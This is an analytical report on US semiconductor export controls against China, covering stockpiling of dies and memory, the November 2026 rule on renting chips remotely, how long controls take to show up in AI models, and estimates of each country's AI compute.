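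Each Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, so 2 million are enough for 1 million chips. CSIS's industry sources said about 75 percent survived packaging at the time, which would leave 750,000 working chips, or some 600,000 H100-equivalents. A million 910Cs also need 8 million memory stacks, more than three quarters of what Epoch AI thinks Huawei had stockpiled. The months of warning about memory controls therefore made the evasion at TSMC much more useful to Huawei. If BIS had restricted memory as soon as the plan leaked, Huawei might have been left with many dies it could not turn into AI chips.

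Epoch AI expects the foreign dies, like the memory, to run out in 2026. Allowing for packaging failures, the chips Huawei made up to the end of 2025 would have used about 1.9 million dies, close to the whole TSMC order. SMIC supplied some of those dies, so part of the TSMC order may have lasted longer. Either way, Huawei's output in 2025 depended heavily on Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, so it is poor evidence of what China can make under the controls. Production from late 2026 will be much better evidence.

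The January 2025 rule also needed a correction. It gave foundries three ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip is restricted, including working with a designer that BIS had approved (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026). In March 2025, CSIS warned that an approved designer might be tempted to order dies on Huawei's behalf. In November 2026, 22 months after the rule, BIS narrowed these options for designers from countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips.

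### Remote access

The gap that allowed Chinese companies to rent restricted chips abroad stayed open longest. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS concluded in January 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and confirmed this in 2014. When BIS restricted AI chips in October 2022, anyone who knew those opinions could see that renting was still legal. BIS issued a rule to close the gap 49 months later. By then lawyers and journalists were both calling the rule "long-awaited", and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that it was nearly ready.

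Under the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS will consider applications for the new licences case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts.

The threshold for "significant" compute, 12 million units of total processing performance or about 758 H100s, allows little training. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At a quarter of that speed, 758 of them would need about 20 months for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Nvidia's B300 has about three and a half times the processing performance of an H100, so 214 of them, or about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, reach the threshold. Unless BIS raises the threshold, it will permit fewer chips with each new generation.

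Sites count together toward the threshold only if their operators link them to share work as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster. An operator could therefore stay below the threshold at each of several unlinked sites. This could matter more for serving users than for training, since a large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly.

The dates in the table come from BIS and Morrison Foerster, except for the December deadline, which comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of a SemiAnalysis report.

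| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15–16 November 2026 | BIS announces the rule and files it for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS publishes the rule, which takes effect the same day |
| 21 December 2026 | Deadline for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for data centres that already served Chinese companies to obtain a licence |

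A data centre that supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue doing so, "or face future export restrictions". An operator that continues without a licence after the February deadline therefore risks losing access to new chips. This is a serious threat to a company that is expanding, but a much weaker one to a company that already has all the chips it wants.

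The rule is stricter than the one on memory in another respect, because it also applies when someone changes the use of chips after export, even if that person took no part in the original sale, as Morrison Foerster explains. An operator that fills a data centre with chips for other customers therefore needs a licence to later give Chinese companies more than the threshold.

Some of the effect came well before February. SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This figure measures disruption. The permanent loss of compute could be much smaller, because delayed contracts may still go ahead under a licence.

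BIS also created uncertainty when it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, because it left doubt about whether Chinese companies' operations outside China still needed a licence to buy advanced chips. It did not say until the end of May 2026, in new guidance, that it would enforce the requirement. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips sellers had exported in the intervening year. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

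### How much time a warning buys

A simple formula gives the value of advance notice to a buyer. Suppose a company normally needs one month's supply each month, and in the *n* months before a restriction it buys *k* times that amount. It acquires *k* × *n* months' supply and uses up *n*, so when the restriction takes effect it has

(*k* − 1) × *n*

months of extra cover. A company that buys three times its normal need for five months gains ten months. Its shortage begins 15 months after the first warning, or *k* × *n*.

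The formula can also be used to calculate the rate of buying from the size of the stockpile. If Huawei had a year's worth of memory in December 2024 after stocking up for four or five months, and had no reserve before the news broke, it must have bought memory at 3.4 to 4 times the rate it normally needed.

Supply limits how large *k* can be. A memory factory cannot triple its output in five months, so a buyer can stock up that fast only if the seller has spare capacity or sells less to other customers. Huawei may have benefited because it mostly wanted HBM2E, an older type of memory than the leading AI chips used.

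The buyer also needs cash. Thirteen million stacks would cost about $3.1 billion at the $15 a gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled memory. Huawei could pay its share of that, but a start-up probably could not.

A stockpile also runs out sooner if the company's needs grow: one that would last ten months at the old rate lasts only about eight if consumption doubles every year. If consumption stays steady and the company can still get a quarter of what it needs by smuggling or from domestic factories, the same stockpile lasts more than thirteen months.

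A stockpile also loses value as technology improves. Most of Huawei's stockpiled HBM2E does not fit the high-bandwidth version of its Ascend 950, so Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use it to make more of its previous chip, the 910C.

The formula applies to one item at a time, but production stops when any essential item runs out. By December 2024, SMIC had bought enough Dutch lithography machines to produce 85,000 wafers a month across its two advanced factories, according to CSIS. It was making only about 20,000 a month at 7 nanometres because it lacked American tools for other steps, such as etching and inspection. The extra lithography machines gave it no more protection from the controls until it could get the missing tools.

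SMIC found American tools at other Chinese companies. *DeepSeek* (2025), Gregory Allen's testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, cites industry sources who said that two chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had legally bought such tools in anticipation of future controls. Some of the tools were never used. One source called the strategy "buy everything you can, while you can". SMIC agreed to buy equipment from the two companies in late 2024 and completed the purchase in early 2025. As a result, Allen said, SMIC expected to reach 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025.

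The episode shows why *n* is hard to choose. After October 2022, Chinese companies could expect more controls of some kind even without a leak about a particular rule, so counting from the first press report gives the minimum length of the warning. An analyst who looks only at the restricted company's purchases may also miss stockpiles that others will later sell to it.

### Immediate effect or advance notice

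Even a few months' notice can undo a year or more of a control's effect, which is a reason for BIS to act without warning. BIS also has reasons to give notice, though some are stronger than others.

Sellers need time to understand and comply with a new rule. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres, foundries and chip exporters have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and companies with several sites have to work out whether BIS would regard those sites as linked. If a rule is unclear and takes effect at once, cautious companies may also stop lawful business. Morrison Foerster says the November rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier data centre projects were legal, so some operators may worry about past sales as well as future ones.

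Allied governments also need time. The United States cannot easily block a product that a foreign company can make without American technology, and an ally that learns of a rule from the newspapers may be less willing to help enforce it. The Netherlands did not restrict deep-ultraviolet lithography machines until mid-2023, several months after the first American rules, and SMIC reportedly acquired its machines before then. The United States might not have been able to stop those sales by acting sooner on its own. It could, however, restrict American etching and inspection tools immediately, and for a time the lack of those tools held back SMIC's production despite its Dutch machines.

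Negotiations do less harm if sales are on hold in the meantime. After ASML's licence for the EUV machine lapsed in June 2019, the company could not ship it to China however long the Dutch and American governments talked. Memory sales were not on hold, so they continued throughout the deliberations.

BIS can act quickly. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for particular exports and takes effect immediately. IFP recommended such a letter to stop H20 exports, and Nvidia disclosed soon afterwards that the government had told it the exports broke existing restrictions. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS needs a general rule to cover other sellers. An interim final rule can take effect on the day it is published, with public comments afterwards. BIS used this procedure for the foundry rule and for remote access.

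The case for notice is therefore weak for anything that buyers can stockpile, such as chips, memory or manufacturing tools. A rule can give companies time to finish deliveries and set up customer checks while barring them from accepting new orders. Rented computing is different because a Chinese developer cannot save unused hours on a Malaysian chip for later. It can rush to finish a training run during the 90 days and keep the model, but it then needs other chips to serve users or train the next one. The November 2026 rule roughly followed this distinction by applying to new shipments immediately and giving existing services until February.

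Long notice also has a political drawback for supporters of a control. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, and the 120-day compliance period gave industry and foreign governments time to lobby the Trump administration. BIS abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with most of its requirements.

### Staffing at BIS

BIS is small for its task. In early 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million, according to CSIS, and semiconductors were one of hundreds of categories of goods it was responsible for. Lin and Heim call it "chronically underfunded and understaffed" and want it to hire chip hardware experts. Such experts might have known about Nvidia's fuses before October 2022, and a rule that accounted for the fuses would have needed no correction.

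Understaffing is a less convincing explanation for the delay that followed. Officials understood the H800 problem by December 2022 at the latest, but the Biden administration took another ten months to act. CSIS blames the delay over memory on government departments being slow to agree, which more employees at BIS would not necessarily fix.

More staff would probably help most in catching evasion, since people have to trace shell companies' orders and inspect warehouses. Yet in February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded a unit that prosecuted companies for offences including export control violations, without saying who would take over its work.

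The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the remote-access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS gave no reason in the announcement, so it is unclear whether it lacked the capacity to write the rule or the White House wanted more control.

A shortage of staff at BIS delays new rules, which lets sales continue in the meantime, but it also delays licensing decisions, which holds up sales once a licence requirement is in force. The November 2026 rule requires existing data centres to have obtained a licence, not just applied for one, by 17 February 2027. If BIS cannot decide the applications in time, operators will have to stop serving their Chinese customers or risk their future supply of chips, even where BIS would eventually have approved the service.

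## Measuring the time between a chip's delivery and a finished model

After a control has cut off supply and buyers have used up their stockpiles, the effect can still take a year or more to show in a model. A company that cannot buy a chip today would have needed time to receive, install and test it, then to run experiments, train a model and prepare that model for release. To estimate when the effect will appear, analysts need to estimate how long each step would have taken.

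### From order to release

The wait for delivery depends on how new the chip is. Nvidia announced its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in March 2024. In January 2025 FAI noted that Nvidia had only recently begun to fill orders and that most would be delayed until towards the end of 2025. The earliest customers therefore waited about nine months from the announcement, and many others faced a wait of up to 20 months.

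The chips also need a building with enough electricity and cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, roughly the electricity use of a million American homes. Companies can start building before their chips arrive, so the wait for the building can overlap with the wait for the chips. Once a building has a roof, Epoch AI assumes that installing racks and networks takes another 150 days. A company in a hurry can build much faster. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years.

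Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to date construction at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, China. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Its structure had been complete since at least February 2025. A second building lacked only some cooling towers that February, but it was not fully running until May 2026. The images can't show whether Huawei was waiting for cooling equipment, chips or something else, so a late building is not in itself evidence of a chip shortage.

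New clusters also break down. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, says that training on a brand-new cluster made faulty chips more likely and required extra maintenance and performance tests. Breakdowns continue after the testing period. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Meta traced 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware.

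Testing has no clear end, so the simplest choice is to count it as part of installation. The policy researcher Erich Grunewald did so in 2025, in the comments on the forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*. He allowed 6 to 12 months for buying and installing chips, and another 6 to 18 months for developing a model on them.

Experiments can take up much of the development time. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the final training run may use a fifth or less of a model's total compute. A final run on the scale of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would take about 49 days (range 33 to 146) on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. If that run is a fifth of the total, the whole programme would occupy the cluster for about eight months. On 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, the final run would in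 theory take five days and the programme less than a month. The time people need to interpret results would add to these figures, but developers can reduce them by doing many of the early experiments on chips they already have.

Final training runs for frontier models have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Epoch puts the economic limit at around nine months, beyond which a developer would gain more by waiting for better chips and methods. Some runs are much shorter, and Cunningham estimates that the delivery company Meituan needed about 33 days to train its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips.

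The last step is to refine and test the model before release. OpenAI finished the main phase of training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model seven months later. Other models have come out within weeks of completing that phase.

### Why existing clusters hide a shortage

A control on sales does not stop a company from using the chips it already owns. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips and plans to have 40,000 in two years. If a rule blocks the purchase, the models planned for the first 20,000 still appear on time, and only those planned for the larger cluster appear late or not at all. Heim and Huang therefore expected the real test of the controls to come when Chinese data centres needed upgrading or expansion.

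Developers can go years before replacing the chips they use to train frontier models. Epoch AI measured the time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For the five designs starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. If the H100's generation, which includes China's H800s, follows the same pattern, it would remain in use for frontier training until about autumn 2026, and possibly until spring 2027, counting from late 2022.

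These lifespans come mostly from developers who were free to buy newer chips. They show when those developers moved on, which may be well before the older ones stopped being useful to someone with no alternative.

Companies need to expand sooner. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, a company that matched the largest data centre and then added no capacity would have a quarter of the record capacity after 14 months.

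Developers can also protect their most important models from a chip shortage by moving other work to weaker chips. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors in 2026 that the company had about 16,000 Huawei AI chips. Cunningham calculates that these could plausibly serve DeepSeek's current users and do much of its post-training, the refinement that follows the main training phase. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. If so, a shortage may show up in flagship models last.

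### Why the American lead is also late

Even American companies, which can buy the newest chips, need time to put them to use. Nvidia says that OpenAI trained and ran GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on a mixture of Blackwell systems and the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. OpenAI trained its next release, GPT-5.3-Codex, entirely on Blackwell systems. It came out on 5 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). That was at least a year after Nvidia began filling Blackwell orders, and delivery and installation took up much of that time.

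Serving a model to users can further delay the benefit of new chips. If a model is too large to run well on older chips, its developer cannot offer it widely until the developer has enough new chips for all its users. Until then, the developer may have to keep its main model small enough to run well on the older chips.

In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American data centres to pass one gigawatt between January and July 2026. It forecast that the most powerful, Colossus 2, would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s, compared with 100,000 at the leading sites of mid-2024. If training and release take six months, the first models to use these sites after they pass one gigawatt would appear between July 2026 and January 2027. A comparison of American and Chinese models from 2025 therefore mostly reflects chips that each side installed in 2024 or earlier, when the difference in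 hardware was smaller.

### Comparing the four types of control

How long a control takes to affect models depends on how many steps lie between the restricted item and a finished model.

| Restricted item | Time until compute falls short | Further time until models show it | Dated case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | About four years or more | One to two years | China lost access to EUV machines in 2019, and the effect on SMIC was apparent by 2023 |
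| High-bandwidth memory | One to two years | Roughly one to two years | Restricted in December 2024; Huawei's stock likely to run out in 2026 |
| Finished chips | 6 to 12 months, plus any stockpile | 6 to 18 months | Restrictions tightened in November 2023 |
| Remote access | None for new contracts, about 90 days for existing ones | A few months | Restricted in November 2026; Z.ai's next large model may slip into 2027 |

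Controls on equipment are the slowest to take effect because they affect only a factory's later output, which then has to go through the same steps as any other chip. The four-year figure comes from Grunewald's judgement that the loss of EUV machines was already limiting SMIC by 2023. He placed memory between equipment and finished chips but gave no figure for it, so the last part of the memory row uses his timing for chips.

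Rented chips have already been delivered, installed and tested. When a Chinese developer loses access to them, its compute falls the same day, and it may have to stop a training run in progress.

### Checking a published forecast

Grunewald estimated that decisions made in 2025 about chips could start to affect Chinese models in 2027, and decisions about chipmaking equipment around 2030. He was responding to the post's argument that chip policy comes too late to matter if AI advances quickly. The post's author accepted the dates and added a note that the exchange probably changed the conclusion about export controls, but also replied that an effect in 2030 would be of little use to anyone who expected the decisive advances by then.

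The decisions of 2025 were a poor test of whether a change in chip supply would show its effect in 2027, because neither changed the supply for long enough to produce a clear one. The United States reversed its halt on H20 sales within months, and Chinese companies had bought no H200s by May 2026.

The October 2023 rule is a better test. If Grunewald's lag of one to two years is right, the rule's first effects should have appeared between late 2024 and late 2025, or somewhat later if companies had stockpiled chips. In October 2024, Xu made a similar prediction in *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026* and linked it to Blackwell. The gap does not seem to have widened so far. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. It also found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights, most of them Chinese,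 have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The two averages group models differently, so they don't prove that the lag has shrunk, but they also don't support the claim that it has grown.

One explanation is that H20s, smuggled chips and rented ones kept China's supply higher than the text of the October 2023 rule implied. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites sources who say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The sources are anonymous, and Chinese companies may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. If the sources are right, much of Moonshot's development still depended on rented chips three years after the rule.

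The forecast for equipment will remain untested until about 2030. The older restriction on EUV machines has had a clear effect on hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger, which uses Huawei's chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The restriction's effect on models is harder to see because Chinese developers have been able to train on foreign chips.

### An example from month 0 to month 28

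Suppose a chip rule takes effect in month 0 and a Chinese developer has a ten-month stockpile. The developer keeps expanding as planned until month 10. Without the rule, it would then have taken 12 months to order and install a new cluster, and another six to train and release a model on it. Because it cannot buy the chips, the first visible effect is that this model is not released around month 28. If the rule took effect in November 2023, month 28 is March 2026.

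The next table changes one step at a time, with dates that also count from November 2023.

| Step | If it takes half as long | If it takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile (10 months) | Month 23, October 2025 | Month 38, January 2027 |
| New cluster (12 months) | Month 22, September 2025 | Month 40, March 2027 |
| Training and release (6 months) | Month 25, December 2025 | Month 34, September 2026 |
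| All three | Month 14, January 2025 | Month 56, July 2028 |

Building the cluster matters most because it is the longest step and its length varies widely. Colossus 1 took four months and Horinger's first building took 20. Training and release could take three months if the run is short, or a year if the run lasts several months and the developer tests the model for as long as OpenAI tested GPT-4. A single company could take twice as long on all three steps, but a whole industry is unlikely to, since some developers will have small stockpiles or buildings ready for new chips.

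Without a stockpile, the effect appears in month 18, within Grunewald's range of one to two years. It can appear sooner if the steps overlap, for example because the developer needed a larger cluster than its stockpile could fill. The example assumes that the rule cuts off supply. If the developer can smuggle or rent half of the chips it wanted, it may release a smaller model on time, and an analyst would have to look for lower quality instead of a late release.

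### What an early evaluation gets wrong

An evaluator who looked at this developer in month 12 could not yet tell whether the control would work. Even without the rule, the new cluster would not have been ready for another ten months, so the developer would have released the same models by month 12. Its busy clusters and improving models would therefore not show that the control had failed.

Much of the argument over DeepSeek came at about this stage. DeepSeek released V3 in month 13 after the October 2023 rule took effect and R1 in month 14. On the example's assumptions, R1's release date would have been a fair time to judge the rule only if every step had taken half as long. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) warned that spring against relying on a "snapshot comparison" of models, which would miss the American advantage in chips. It also predicted that China would probably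 match American models in 2025. By Epoch AI's measure, China did not, so allowing for the delay did not make its short-term forecast of the models accurate.

Supporters of a control make the opposite mistake if they credit it with every delay that follows. Z.ai had planned to release its large GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, the month the remote-access rule took effect. A source told The Business Times that the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The source also said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, so only that additional delay would be due to the rule. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, so an analyst who only counted releases would have missed the delay.

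In the first year, orders, deliveries, construction and rental prices are more informative than finished models. Within days of the remote-access rule, data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. One month's price change could have other causes, but a loss of Chinese demand would produce this kind of early sign.

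For the October 2023 rule, month 28 has already passed, so its defenders now need evidence that particular steps took much longer or that supply continued. If they say that rented chips replaced the missing supply, the effects should appear after the remote-access rule restricts renting. Developers cannot stockpile rented computing, and the clusters already exist, so the only remaining lag is the six months for training and release. The rule covers new contracts from November 2026 and sets a February 2027 deadline for existing ones, so its first effects should appear between May and August 2027.

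## Counting each side's computing power year by year

The size of a control's effect on models depends on how much compute each side has, so it cannot be inferred from the date the effect should begin. Analysts know some parts of each side's total much better than others.

### The account

For the chips that a country's companies own, the account is:

stock this year = stock last year − retired chips + legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips

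Every term is in H100-equivalents. Adding rented chips gives the compute that the country's developers can use:

usable compute = stock this year + chips rented abroad

Rented chips need a separate line because they do not carry over from one year to the next. A company that buys 10,000 chips in 2025 and another 10,000 in 2026 has 20,000 that year, while a company that rents 10,000 in each year has only 10,000.

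Counting chips by owner and counting them by user can give very different results. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so they hardly appear in a count of owners. If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, the chips are American by ownership but Chinese by use. Epoch AI's count of owners assigns rented chips to the cloud company. Anyone who adds those chips to China's side in a count of use has to subtract them from the owner's side.

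Published estimates mostly ignore retired chips. This has mattered little so far because the stock of chips has grown so quickly. When it triples in a year, two thirds of the chips are less than a year old. Retirements will matter more if China's purchases slow. Smuggled chips may also have shorter lives, since Nvidia does not service them.

### What China owned at the end of 2025

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's computing power source by source. The figures for legal imports are the most certain, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s, enough for 57 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3. They also bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, although ChinaTalk says the H20 is arguably better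 than the H100 at serving users.

Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts as domestic production. Nine smaller companies, led by Alibaba's chip business T-Head, made the rest. These figures use rated speeds, which Chinese chips may not reach. ChinaTalk counts an Ascend 910C as 0.77 of an H100, but the Council on Foreign Relations cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performs at 60 percent of an H100. Using their figure would remove about 110,000 H100-equivalents from the total. Many of Huawei's chips also contain dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung, so the "domestic" label overstates how much of this production is Chinese.

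The number of smuggled chips is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China illegally through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. About 160,000 arrived in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. (The medians for single years do not add up exactly to the median for the total.)

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected cases. It assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, but possibly as little as a tenth or as much as four fifths. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number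 of sellers in China by the volume each handles, which gave 700,000.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is well within Epoch AI's range, but this agreement provides less support than two independent estimates would, because both draw on a model that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist built for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The estimates are also sensitive to single events. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of one criminal case.

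The table combines ChinaTalk's figures with Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling.

| China at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports since 2020 | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Total owned | about 2.0 million | | Sum of the lines above |
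| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Total usable | about 3.1 million | | Sum of owned and rented |

ChinaTalk's own total is 2.8 million because it uses a lower figure for smuggling. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished. Corvino warned that his method involved more guesswork and that both of them could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

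A reader of ChinaTalk's first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The total equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure counts 16-bit operations, not far below the 2.0 million in the table, but only 800,000 if it counts 8-bit operations.

### Why one estimate is 5 percent and another is 10

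Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in China.

The lower figure comes from sales of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips to Chinese companies, and leaves out smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese makers. The higher figure comes from customs records and domestic production, so it counts chips by destination rather than by buyer. Customs records can contain signs of smuggling that sales figures miss. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

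The items in the table roughly account for the difference. Legal imports and Huawei's chips come to 1.16 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 6 percent of a world total of about 20 million. Adding the smaller Chinese makers and the median estimate of smuggling brings China's share to 10 percent. The close match is partly luck, since Epoch AI's range for smuggling puts that share anywhere from 8 to 15 percent.

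The United States has 72 percent of the world's compute according to the customs records, or 14.4 million H100-equivalents if the world total is 20 million. That is about 12 times the compute of the chips that China legally imported or that Huawei made, 7 times everything China owns, and 5 times everything it can use, so a quoted compute gap means little unless it specifies which chips are counted.

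### Rented compute

Chinese companies have rented chips abroad on a large scale. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ChinaTalk counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so the deal covers about 37,500 H100-equivalents. It would take about 27 deals of that size to reach ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100-equivalents.

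*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents for the US compute that China rents through the cloud. The lower figure comes from rentals reported by journalists and companies. The upper figure is all the compute that anyone could rent. King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 and removed sales to China and to companies without a cloud business, leaving about 16 million. Removing the compute reserved for American frontier developers left 11 million, and a closer look at smaller owners reduced this to 9 million. It is implausible that China rents all of this remaining compute. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate.

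Cloud companies have not disclosed how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones but did not learn what share goes to those customers. The licence applications that data centres must file under the November 2026 rule could give the US government its first systematic count of these rentals.

Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are feasible because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the chips in a training run can all be in one Malaysian building while the engineers work in Beijing. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a more serious obstacle.

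### What American developers use

National totals include chips that do little for frontier AI, such as those used to recommend videos or adverts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute individual developers use, whether or not they own it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million.

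Together, these five developers used about 6.1 million, twice China's usable total. OpenAI alone had nearly as much as all Chinese companies owned. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. That estimate fits the count of chips Chinese companies own, but not a count that includes the chips they rent.

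Chinese compute is also spread across many owners and sites. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 by August 2026. It then had 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States, a gap of 14 to 1, which is twice the gap between the two countries' chip totals. For a single large training run, the size of the best available site can matter more than the national total.

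### How the gap compounds

Suppose one country has four times as much compute as another. The larger stock triples every year and the smaller one doubles.

| | Start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger stock | 4 | 12 | 36 | 108 |
| Smaller stock | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Compute gap | 4 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 13.5 to 1 |

The gap grows by half each year, so after *t* years it is 4 × (3/2)<sup>*t*</sup>. The smaller side loses no chips and has four times as many after two years, so its developers could truthfully report rapid growth throughout. Small differences in growth also matter. If the smaller stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the gap after two years would be less than 6 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

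The estimates for 2025 allow a rough reconstruction of the real gap. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 implies about 6 million at the end of 2024 and 1.8 million at the end of 2023. In the next table, the United States has 72 percent of the total in each year. The figures for China are based on three assumptions: H20 sales were spread evenly over the five quarters to April 2025, Huawei's output in 2024 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the smaller makers had produced half their chips by the end of 2023.

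| End of year | United States (millions of H100-equivalents) | China, owned chips (millions) | Compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | 0.3 | about 4 to 1 |
| 2024 | 4.4 | 0.9 | about 5 to 1 |
| 2025 | 14.4 | 2.0 | about 7 to 1 |

On these figures, the gap grew by about 30 percent a year. The early numbers are especially rough, but Epoch AI also found that China's share of ownership has fallen. Predictions that the American lead in compute would grow can be checked at the end of 2027 against the ratio of about 5 to 1 at the end of 2024. That ratio excludes rented chips, for which there is no comparable estimate from the end of 2024.

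Smuggling narrowed the gap considerably. Without it, China would have owned about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the gap would have been between 10 and 11 to 1. Perfect enforcement of the existing rules might have widened the gap more than many new rules would, although some buyers of smuggled chips would have turned to rented or Chinese chips.

### Where the withheld chips go

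Export controls can also increase American compute. When customers want more chips than factories can make, a chip that China cannot buy will usually go to someone else. CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on how quickly companies can add AI compute. The Institute for Progress reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, expected Nvidia to fall short of demand even with at least $1 trillion in sales of its two newest chip generations through 2027.

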